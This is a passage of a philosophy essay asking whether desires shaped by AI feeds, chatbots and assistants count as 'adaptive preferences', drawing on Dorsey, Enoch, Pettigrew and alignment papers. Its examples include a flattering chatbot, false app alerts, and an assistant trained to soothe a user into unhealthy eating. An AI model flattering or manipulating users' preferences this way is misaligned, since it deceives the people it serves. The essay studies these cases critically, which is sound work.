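A child who comes to like the piano her parents made her practise has adapted, in von Weizsäcker's sense, and so has the woman who stopped wanting an education. Only the woman's case troubles us, so the problem may not be adaptation itself. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey (2018) observes that adaptive preferences look like exceptions to the rule that preferences matter in morality, politics and accounts of what is good for a person, and that philosophers often adjust their theories to fit them. He argues that something other than adaptation always explains what is wrong with these preferences. If he is right, it matters much less whether desires cultivated by AI are adaptive.

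### Two tests for an explanation

Dorsey sets two requirements for any explanation of why adaptive preferences are problematic. The first, which we can call the upbringing test, is that it must distinguish them from the ordinary preferences we get from our upbringing. For example, we do not discount a person's liking for her family's cooking, even though she did not choose what her family cooked. The second, the relevance test, is that adaptation must be part of what makes the preference problematic. An explanation fails this test if it would condemn the same preference however it had come about.

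Suppose that Freya wants to play the trumpet, but the school band has only a trombone left (the two instruments come from Dorsey). Within a week she decides that trombones are better, and at sixteen she still thinks so. Her brother plays the trumpet because their father did. Freya's preference is adaptive and her brother's isn't, but it would be odd to respect his more than hers.

An explanation that appeals to objective values, such as Nussbaum's, passes the upbringing test because going without an education is bad for a person and playing the trombone is not. But it fails the relevance test. A woman with good schools nearby who scorned learning because a beloved aunt did would miss just as much as the woman whose parents kept her at home.

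An appeal to autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. If it requires only that people would endorse their preferences on reflection, Freya meets the requirement, and the woman without schooling may too. If it requires that people know where their preferences came from, Freya's brother may fail, since he may never have wondered why he likes trumpets. He probably meets Colburn's stricter requirement, that the explanation for a preference could still hold if the person discovered it. But the cinema audience fails that requirement without having adapted to a shortage of anything, so adaptation is at most one form of what Colburn objects to.

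Adding injustice does not rescue these explanations, because a desire formed under unjust limits can still be a person's own, and consent can be flawed even when the person is free to refuse. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. Enoch thinks this love is no less his own, even though an injustice left him with little else to want. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Richard Pettigrew describes a patient who has been taught by novels, films, school lessons and her parents that only a productive life has value. She therefore agrees to an operation that may kill her. She could refuse it, but Pettigrew still thinks that something is wrong with her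 consent.

### Bruckner's defence

The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whose definition of adaptive preferences Enoch takes as a starting point, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. We normally assume that wanting something gives a person some reason to pursue it, even if other reasons may outweigh that one. Bruckner thinks we should presume the same of a want that arose in response to what was available. He distinguishes the preferences worth pursuing from the others by asking whether the person endorses them on reflection, as Freya presumably does hers.

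He admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. People can reflect and still endorse preferences that contradict each other, so not every kind of reflection is enough. But nobody could meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. He also resists the idea that someone wastes her life if she aims far below her talents to avoid frustration.

A person's endorsement of a preference is poor evidence that it is autonomous when the pressure to adapt is greatest. Enoch discusses a woman in a very patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Enoch thinks she is less autonomous if she identifies with this preference completely than if part of her rebels against it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes how endorsement can adapt along with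 the preference. A gay man in a strict religious community comes to prefer relationships with women. Then, because the community also limits what sort of person he can be, he comes to prefer being someone with that preference.

A chatbot could weaken the safeguard in another way. If Leo asks the same system that has been praising his rare gift whether he really wants to open a café, his reflection will start from the flattery. His endorsement would be worth more if he talked to his sister first.

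### The AI cases without the word

Suppose Owen loses two hours of sleep to his evening clips. That would be a good objection to the clips, and it would be just as good if he had picked up the habit from a flatmate. If flattery has made Leo confident, we can object that he has learned nothing about his abilities. If Nora has never thought of the choir, Sunstein can say that she is less free than she might be. These objections are just as strong whether or not the wants are adaptive.

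Critics of AI can therefore avoid the relevance test by no longer calling these desires adaptive. They still have to pass the upbringing test, which is harder than it looks. Owen never noticed his tastes changing, but that isn't a sufficient objection, because Freya's brother didn't notice either, and nobody says Nora's grandmother was manipulated when she learned what to want from one street. Harm is a better objection, since we can measure lost sleep and would object to a father who caused it. Strictly covert influence may also be a sufficient objection, but there is little evidence that feeds depend on it. A critic could point out that the feed's operator gains from an extra hour of Owen's attention, while his father would not. That difference is real, but music teachers also charge by the hour, so the critic would have to show that the operator's interest conflicts with Owen's.

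Even in Ruth's case, her lack of friends and the town's neglect would be at least as bad if she still longed for company, and she would probably be lonelier. If her preferences are sour grapes, they did not create the problem and may have made it easier to bear. But they do affect what we can learn by asking her what she wants, and whether she will ever ask the town for ramps.

### Adaptation as a mistake

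*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), a reply to Dorsey, grants that many adaptive preferences are harmless but argues that in some cases adapting is itself a mistake. Suppose a driver is choosing between two cars and, because she has a long commute, cares more about fuel economy than an elegant interior. If she can't get the economical car, she can sensibly buy the elegant one. But if she then decides that fuel economy never mattered much, she is mistaken, because her commute is just as long as before. The economical car being unavailable affects what she should buy, but it doesn't change what makes a car good for her. People make the same mistake when they redefine "a good car" to fit the one they can get.

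Enoch arrives at a similar diagnosis. He relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between reasons that concern the thing a person wants and reasons that concern the state of wanting it. If someone offers you a fortune to want a saucer of mud, you have a reason to bring yourself to want it, but the mud is no more desirable than before. Enoch's main example is a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose great music. If she now chooses philosophy over law, she has not adapted, since she always preferred philosophy to law. She has adapted if she comes to say that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. Composing is as worthwhile as it was before, but wanting to do it has become painful.

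This explanation passes both of Dorsey's tests. Freya's brother has made no such mistake, and nobody could make it without responding to the lack of an option. So Dorsey goes too far if he means that adaptation never explains what is wrong with a preference. But the mistake is mild. Enoch says that it may be well worth making, that it need not be anyone's fault, and that it does not make a preference any less a person's own. The teenager may be much happier for it. The woman without schooling may have reasoned exactly as the teenager did, but the teenager does not need an aid programme. So something more than this mistake must have alarmed Sen and Nussbaum.

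The explanation also does not apply to cases in which no option has been lost or seems to have been. Owen lost interest in essays, but not because he could not get them. He was not responding to any reason, good or bad, and Enoch denies that preferences are irrational merely because they form that way. Leo is confident because he takes automatic praise for a judgement of his talents, which is an ordinary mistake about evidence. The explanation does apply, however, if Leo now finds doctors' work dull because a chatbot wrongly told him that a medical career was closed to him. He would then have made the same mistake as the driver.

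### Adaptation as evidence

Adaptation might be a useful sign of a fault without being the fault, just as spots are a useful sign of measles but aren't what makes it dangerous. The weaker version of this claim is that adaptation makes a person's contentment worthless as evidence that she is well off, and the stronger is that adaptation is evidence that she is badly off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women in a district have had enough schooling and 100 have not. If none has adapted, 90 of the women with enough schooling say they are content with what they had, and so do 20 of the others. A woman who says she is content has then probably had enough, since 90 of the 110 contented women (82%) have. Now suppose the women without enough schooling adapt, so that 90 in each group say they are content. Half of the contented women have then had enough schooling, the same share as among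 all 200 women. A woman's answer therefore no longer helps us tell whether she had enough schooling, but it isn't evidence that she was deprived.

The stronger claim holds only if some sign of adaptation is more common among the deprived. If 60 of the women without schooling and only 10 of the women with schooling speak of books with contempt, then 60 of the 70 contemptuous women, or 86%, lack schooling. Hearing a woman speak this way would be a good reason to check whether she lacks schooling.

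The weaker claim also applies to AI, even though nobody has removed an option. If feeds leave people content whether or not watching is good for them, then we learn as little from Owen's contentment as from the woman's. How far this has happened is an empirical question. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed still disagreed with the ranking about political tweets, so their answers had not simply followed the feed and were still informative.

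The stronger claim mostly does not apply to desires cultivated by AI. In cases of sour grapes, people stop wanting what they cannot get, so the change is evidence that they lack something. But people may grow fond of a feed that serves them well just as readily as one that serves them badly. If we learn that Owen's tastes have adapted to his feed, we have a reason to stop relying on his satisfaction as evidence of how well he is doing, but we don't yet have a reason to think he is missing anything. To find that out, we would have to look at his sleep, his friendships and what he does when the feed is off.

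It also helps to ask people what they would prefer, not only how content they are. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomy bags, who are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than patients whose bags are temporary. They would still rather not need a bag, and could easily say so if asked, so their preferences have not adapted even though their feelings have.

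Some critics think that calling a person's firmly held preferences unreliable questions her rationality and shuts out people who already have too little say. Begon answers that these criticisms rely on an ambiguity between two uses of "adaptive preference". Saying that a person's preference is poor evidence of what would benefit her need not insult her. Ruth may reason perfectly well, and she knows more than any researcher about getting around her town in a wheelchair. But if she says she is fine without friends, that may still not show what she would gain from having some.

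Dorsey could accept all of this, because his argument concerns what makes these preferences problematic and not how we find the problem.

### What society owes

The woman without schooling may be worse off, and someone may also owe her something. In *Adaptive preferences*, Terlazzo (2015) distinguishes theories of how adaptive preferences affect a person's well-being from political theories, which aim to help reduce oppression. Adaptation might matter to a political theory even if it does not matter to a theory of well-being.

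One reason to separate whether an adaptive preference is bad for someone from whether the pressure that produced it was wrong is that the first question may not have a single answer. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from her standpoint at one time in her life and good from her standpoint at another, because some experiences change what people care about. A case in Pettigrew's essay on consent shows how this could happen. Holt never wanted children but has one because their partner presses for it and their society punishes the childless. Looking after the child changes Holt, who used to find make-believe games dull and now sees them as a way of growing close. Holt is glad of this change but would once have called it a loss. It would be strange to have to settle which view is right before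 objecting to the punishments.

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places requirements on the options available to a person rather than on the option she ends up preferring. We can then criticise a village that has no school for girls without telling any of its women that they want the wrong things. But if society owes them a school whatever they want, their adaptation again seems irrelevant to the objection.

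Adaptation becomes relevant again when someone uses a person's lack of interest to excuse a wrong done to her. Enoch retells the fable so that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a story. The fox then stops wanting them. Enoch says that this new preference is not autonomous, because a violation of the fox's rights shaped it, so Aesop can hardly defend himself by pointing out that the fox no longer minds. Most people who are wronged are at least left with a complaint, and adaptation can take that away too. Enoch adds that a preference is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the larger its part in forming the preference. Even then, the person keeps the final say over her own life, and an official who disregards her preference may wrong her again.

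Dorsey would have an answer to this too. If Aesop had hypnotised the fox into disliking grapes, Aesop's excuse would be just as bad, even though the fox would not have adapted to anything. Enoch's principle concerns wants shaped by injustice, and adaptation is one of several ways injustice can shape them. It may well be the most common, which would explain why political writers give it so much attention.

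Terlazzo's requirement gives Owen and Nora little ground for complaint, because they still have almost every option they might want. It does give Ruth a complaint against the town. Enoch's principle covers more cases, because a person can suffer an injustice without losing an option. If the chatbot's provider hid the café chain's payments, it wronged Leo in a way that helped form his desire, even though he can still train to teach. Enoch's principle therefore applies best to AI, but it also relies least on the concept of adaptation.

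Pettigrew doubts that the principle is right as it stands. He imagines a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency and lives in a violently homophobic society. The man can't fight the police alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and in time their shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now rather win with them than by himself. Oppression shaped this preference by closing off the alternative, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it any less the man's own.

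In the essay on consent, he suggests that what matters is how much room the process leaves a person to make up her own mind, and what resources she has for doing so. Threats leave little room. The patient who thinks that only productive lives have value has enough room but no access to other ways of thinking. Holt does best by this standard, having been forced into long contact with a child but then left to decide what to make of it.

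This gives a mixed result for Owen. He has long watched clips, and his liking for them comes from paying attention to them, much as Holt's love of parenting comes from paying attention to it. His indifference to essays came from not seeing any, so it has no such support. But Pettigrew is discussing pressure that is already unjust, and he leaves open what to say about pressure from a just source. So we would first have to show that the feed wrongs Owen before applying Pettigrew's account to him.

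Pettigrew's other objection to Enoch concerns a system that produces exactly the preferences it then satisfies. Whether such a system is unjust depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies count. But on Enoch's principle, whether they count depends on whether the system is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter, not just that it would be hard to discover. His example is a society that raises women to care for others and men to pursue their own interests, and offers both suitable roles. A feed that trains its viewers to like the content it already has would be a small system of the same kind. A critic who says that the viewers' wants do not count because the feed is unjust has to explain the injustice without assuming that those wants do not count, which may be hard to do.

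Enoch sees part of the danger and says the injustice cannot be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. A critic of feeds therefore needs a wrong that we can identify before we decide how much weight to give Owen's desires. A hidden payment would qualify, as would a deliberate obstacle to leaving, such as the one that may keep Mina on a platform she would like everyone to quit. If the operator has done neither and has only shown Owen many clips he enjoyed, we have no reason based on justice to discount his desire for more.

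## What is gained and lost by widening the concept

We could still call Owen's desire for clips adaptive, even if nobody has wronged him. Other writers have already widened the term. Von Weizsäcker uses it for people who grow fond of whatever they have, and Cholbi uses it for ordinary employees in rich countries. But when we call a desire adaptive, we usually go on to look for a remedy, and if the label is wrong, Owen may get a remedy designed for a different problem.

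### One habit, four diagnoses

Suppose that Owen now wants three hours of his feed every night. He could have come to want this in several ways.

He may have adapted to losing football. He used to play on weekday evenings, until the council closed the sports hall, and the nearest pitch is now an hour away. He missed the game for a while. Then he began to say that football was for people who had never grown up, and he filled the time by watching clips.

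He may be addicted. The hall is still open, and most nights he means to go out after watching for half an hour, but he watches for three hours and is annoyed with himself.

The operator may have manipulated him. Every evening, around the time he gets bored, the app falsely notifies him that a friend has sent him a video.

Or he may have acquired a taste by learning. He came across a clip about how engineers build bridges, looked for more, and now knows a lot about bridges. He could explain to a sceptical friend why these clips are worth watching.

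| Diagnosis | What went wrong | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Owen lost something he valued and stopped valuing it | Whoever can bring it back, here the council | Reopen the hall and give him time to try football again |
| Addiction | He keeps watching when he would rather stop | Owen, with help from the operator and perhaps a doctor | A lock at ten o'clock, no automatic next clip, treatment if he needs it |
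| Manipulation | The operator deceived him | The operator, or a regulator if it refuses | Stop the false alerts and tell users about them |
| Learned taste | Nothing | Nobody | None |

None of these remedies can replace another. If Owen is addicted, the council cannot help him by opening the hall, because it is already open. He needs fewer options at ten o'clock. The man who lost his football does need more options, and ending the false alerts would not bring football back. If Owen has simply learned to like bridges, a lock on his phone would be a nuisance.

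The diagnosis also affects which of a user's instructions an AI assistant should follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. She could type the same words whether she is struggling with a craving or has reconsidered how she wants to live. We may want the assistant to keep to her original request if she is struggling with a craving, but it should follow the new one if she has reconsidered.

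Several of these things can happen to one person. The council may close the hall, Owen may turn to clips, and the false alerts may then keep him watching after the hall reopens. The council and the operator would then each have something to put right, and calling the whole episode adaptation would excuse the operator.

### When more options do not help

Restoring options is the natural remedy for deprivation. It is also an attractive one, because the person keeps the choice.

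When a want forms while many options are available, there may be no missing option to restore. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Owen ended up clicking on clips with probability 0.70 and on essays with probability 0.20, even though essays were available throughout. The operator could add ten thousand more essays to its catalogue without Owen seeing any of them, because the feed shows him whatever he is more likely to click on.

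To undo the change, the operator would have to show him essays whether or not he was likely to click. If each essay raised his probability of clicking on essays by 0.01 and lowered his probability of clicking on clips by the same amount, it would take 25 rounds to bring both to 0.45. He would click about 8 times in those rounds, compared with 20.5 times if the feed had kept showing him clips. The operator would lose more than half its clicks, so it is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

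Putting essays in Owen's feed would also be a different kind of remedy from opening a school, because the operator would again be cultivating a taste. A woman can walk past a school and be unchanged by it, whereas in the example the essays change what Owen wants simply by appearing in his feed.

One alternative is to change the system so that it shifts tastes less in future. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* recommends estimating the shifts a recommender would cause and building it to avoid the undesirable ones. This may well be the right approach to feeds. But somebody must still decide which shifts are undesirable, and the fable of the fox doesn't help with that, because Owen, unlike the fox, has not lost an option that could be given back to him.

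### What a wider concept would explain

The best reason to extend the concept is that it explains why a user's satisfaction does not justify the system that produced it. People who build recommenders need this reminder. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that the usual measures of accuracy treat what users do as the ground truth about how satisfied they are.

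Asking users directly would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine that a developer has trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help. Her satisfaction does not justify what the assistant did, for the same reason that the fox's indifference to the grapes does not justify keeping them from him.

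Although satisfaction is weak evidence in both cases, one reason to keep the two problems apart is that a safeguard against one can fail against the other. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests from the literature on nudging, which means steering people's choices without forcing them. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a nudge that manipulated her preferences could pass this test, and suggests that she should approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. Alice's assistant fails Pettigrew's test, as it should. But the programme that raised the awareness of malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh might have failed it too, because the women might have seen no point in the programme if someone had asked them in advance. Requiring approval in advance protects people whose wants a system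 might corrupt, but it is a poor safeguard for people whose wants deprivation has already reduced.

A wider concept would also let us criticize a system without showing that anyone did wrong, since the preference of Elster's fox is adaptive even though nobody wronged the fox. Franklin and colleagues observe that people who try to change behaviour professionally often defend their methods by saying they don't limit or force anyone's options. If preferences change along with behaviour, that defence is incomplete, because a person can keep every option and lose her interest in most of them. Graff's account of negligence supports the same criticism, though, and has the advantage of identifying somebody who should have taken more care.

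Finally, extending the concept would direct attention to what people were never offered. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites a standard example from the literature on capabilities, the difference between fasting and starving. Both people go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Similarly, of two users who watch nothing but clips, one may have swiped past a hundred essays while the other was never shown one. Their viewing records would look the same. An auditor concerned with adaptation would therefore ask the operator for a record of what it had shown them, though that record would be useful whatever we call their preferences.

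### What it would cost

Widening the concept would take some force from the term in the cases that gave rise to it. If critics use the same term for women without clean water and for a man who watches too many clips, an official who has heard it mostly in connection with phones may not take it seriously when it is applied to water. The loss would be greatest for the injustice accounts. On Cudd's view, calling a woman's preference adaptive is partly an accusation against the society she lives in, and nobody could infer that accusation from the term if it also covered Owen.

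Widening the concept would also make it hard to say which preferences are not adaptive. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people form their preferences through interaction with tools, media and one another. Even asking about a preference can change it. In one experiment, people looked more favourably on a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the odds were identical. If outside influence were enough to make a preference adaptive, a patient's choice of treatment would be adaptive whenever her doctor's wording influenced it. If we discounted her choice for that reason, we would have to discount everyone else's too, including that of whoever decided for her.

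If the concept is widened, ordinary users might not be believed. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of AI companionship, starts from users' own motives and suspends judgement about them. Its participants described emotional release, self-expression and a sense of company, and some stopped using their companions after a time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes one user who says that chatbots have made them less bored and lonely, and another who says that relying on them too much leads them to "avoid real connections". If a critic dismisses the contented user as having adapted but believes the unhappy one, no user could ever give evidence in the chatbots' favour. The unhappy user's remark is also a reason to think that people can often tell when a companion is harming them, so the critic should have some independent sign of adaptation before dismissing what the contented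 user says.

A woman who hears her attachment called an "adaptive preference" will probably take it as a comment on her state of mind, even if Begon is right that the term need not be insulting.

The wider term can also hide who did the influencing. Adapting is something a person does, usually to circumstances that nobody is adjusting in response, such as the height of the fox's trellis. If we say that Owen adapted to his feed, we describe a change in him and leave out the company that tuned the feed to him for several years. A concept that doesn't imply wrongdoing is useful when there was none, but we should say so when an operator has sent a man fake messages from his friends.

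### How AI researchers use the idea

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want, have begun to treat changing preferences as a central problem. Most of their work concerns any preference a system has shaped, whether or not the person lacked options.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the idea in both ways. They cite Sen and Nussbaum for the claim that our preferences adapt to what is available to us, which is adaptation to constraint. They later cite the same works when they ask what an AI system should do if a person's preferences adapt to "potentially oppressive or addictive" environments. But an addictive environment, such as a casino with plenty of slot machines, need not lack anything.

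Carroll and colleagues mention Elster only in an appendix, where they describe adaptive preferences as changes that happen to a person unintentionally. This description omits a central feature of Elster's example, in which the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them. It therefore also covers someone who picks up a taste for jazz from a flatmate, or whose appetite declines with age.

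Carroll and colleagues' main argument does not depend on Elster. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original standards, the first conspiracy theory is worth -100. It converts him, and by his new standards each later one is worth 100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in gets -100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. A system that always used Bob's initial standards would leave him alone, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when it started, it would keep him one. They compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

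They also point out that we could tell a different story with the same numbers and feel quite differently about it. For example, Bob might have hated his first piano lesson and loved the rest. So we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether Bob has learned something, adapted to a loss or been manipulated. To find out, we would have to know what else he could have done and how the change came about, and a very broad concept of adaptation leaves out this information.

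Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences, though they regard such influence as natural and unavoidable. They do not use the term "adaptive preference". In their proposal, the system should serve the person's well-being under several constraints. It must not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate. Another constraint limits how far her preferences may move. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences she would be expected to have with the system and those she would have under a baseline such as minimal intervention. The sum of Δ(t) over time must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must stay below a maximum at every step.

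For Owen, we can measure the distance as the sum of the changes in his two probabilities, with no change as the baseline. After 20 rounds of clips, he has moved by 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, and 20 rounds of essays would have moved him as far. A limit of 0.30 would rule out both, although the essays would have made him a reader. The limit therefore guards against large influence in general, but it can't be used to detect adaptation to a lack of options.

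It could even protect such adaptation. If a girl has given up on schooling because her village has no school, and an AI tutor revives her interest, her preferences would move a long way from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran recognize this difficulty and suggest comparing an educational system to a human tutor rather than to no intervention. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In effect, they have to bring back the older problem of deprivation as an exception to a rule designed for a different problem.

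In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that if AI makes intelligence abundant, something should count as economically valuable to the extent that it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish. Ruan refers to "adaptive or manipulated preferences" without defining either term, though the "or" suggests a distinction between them. Ruan's main worry is that a system may become very good at satisfying wants that it has created, strengthened or narrowed. This covers any shaped preference, but Ruan also mentions systems that change how feasible an option seems, which is close to adaptation in Elster's sense.

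Ruan concludes that engagement should never be the only measure of welfare for a system that adapts to its users, and that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the stronger the safeguards should be. This seems sensible on either meaning. The meaning matters more when Ruan answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that relying on people's preferences isn't neutral, because it favours those who already have more, as well as adaptive preferences and the institutions that shape choice. This argument is persuasive about a woman who wants little because she has had little, but less so about Owen. If he likes his clips and could easily do something else, a critic who overrides him can hardly claim to be correcting an inequality.

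Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their role rather than target preferences, which derive from people's values and reasons. A general-purpose assistant should then act as a good assistant would, by admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping her make hard choices without making them for her, and respecting other people too. They think developers partly do this already, because people who compare a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and likewise treats preferences as proxies for values, norms and reasons.

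This proposal has a clear advantage in Owen's case, because an assistant could ask what would help him without first deciding whether his desire for three hours of clips was his own. But what would help him depends partly on why he has that desire. If he gave up football because the hall closed, a good assistant might mention a team-mate who drives to the distant pitch. If he loves bridges, it might find him a better series about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets a person's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but does not manipulate or restrict them. They also grant that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Role-based norms can require a developer to care about the difference without specifying how to detect it.

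### Extend, restrict, or look for lost options

Franklin and colleagues come closest to extending the concept, because they apply Colburn's account to AI without asking whether the person lacked options. They take his account to rule out induced addiction as well as manipulation. A defender of this position can say that the fox's inability to reach the grapes was incidental, and that it shouldn't matter whether the hidden cause of a want was a high trellis or a ranking algorithm.

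The difference matters at least for the remedy, since a ladder would help only the fox, who can't reach the grapes. The wider concept also fits addiction badly, because a man who watches clips until one in the morning may know exactly why he does it and still keep watching. Critics who care about hidden causes would lose nothing by speaking of covert influence, which is Colburn's own term and doesn't suggest that anyone lacks options.

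Others, such as Cudd, would restrict the concept to cases of injustice. They can then keep the term as an accusation and say that Owen's habits, however unfortunate, belong under another heading. Dorsey goes further and doubts that adaptation explains what is wrong even in the original cases. But if we restrict the concept to injustice, we must settle whether an injustice has occurred before we can describe what happened to someone. If a storm, rather than the council, had destroyed the sports hall, Owen might have come to sneer at football in the same way, and his contentment would be just as poor a guide to what he would gain from a new hall.

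A position between these two would keep the term for cases in which a person's options shrink, or the person believes they have, whether or not anyone is to blame. None of the AI papers discussed here argues for this position, but it follows from Elster's definition. It also has the practical merit of matching the diagnosis to a suitable remedy, since restoring options can help only where somebody has lost them. It would cover Ruth, if hers is a case of sour grapes, and Leo's imagined contempt for medicine, but not Owen's taste for clips or Nora's ignorance of the choir.

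This would not exempt AI from criticism, because AI systems can remove options even for people who never use these systems. Suppose a reading group of twelve needs at least six members to keep its room at the library. Seven of them begin to spend their evenings on their feeds, and the group closes. Iris, one of the remaining five, has never owned a smartphone. She misses the group at first, but two years later she says it was always rather dull. Her preference may be adaptive in the full sense, and feeds helped to cause it even though she never used one.

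It is hard to say when an option is gone. Elster's feasible set either contains an option or does not, but most things become harder to get by degrees. Iris could join a group in the next town, and Owen could travel an hour to play football. An essay that appears after four hundred clips is still in the feed. We might say that an option is gone when an ordinary person who wanted it would give up trying. By that test, the distant pitch is gone for someone who works late, but the essay is not, since Owen can search for it in a few seconds. Any such line will be somewhat arbitrary, but a researcher can measure how long a bus takes or how many steps a search requires without first deciding what Owen ought to want.
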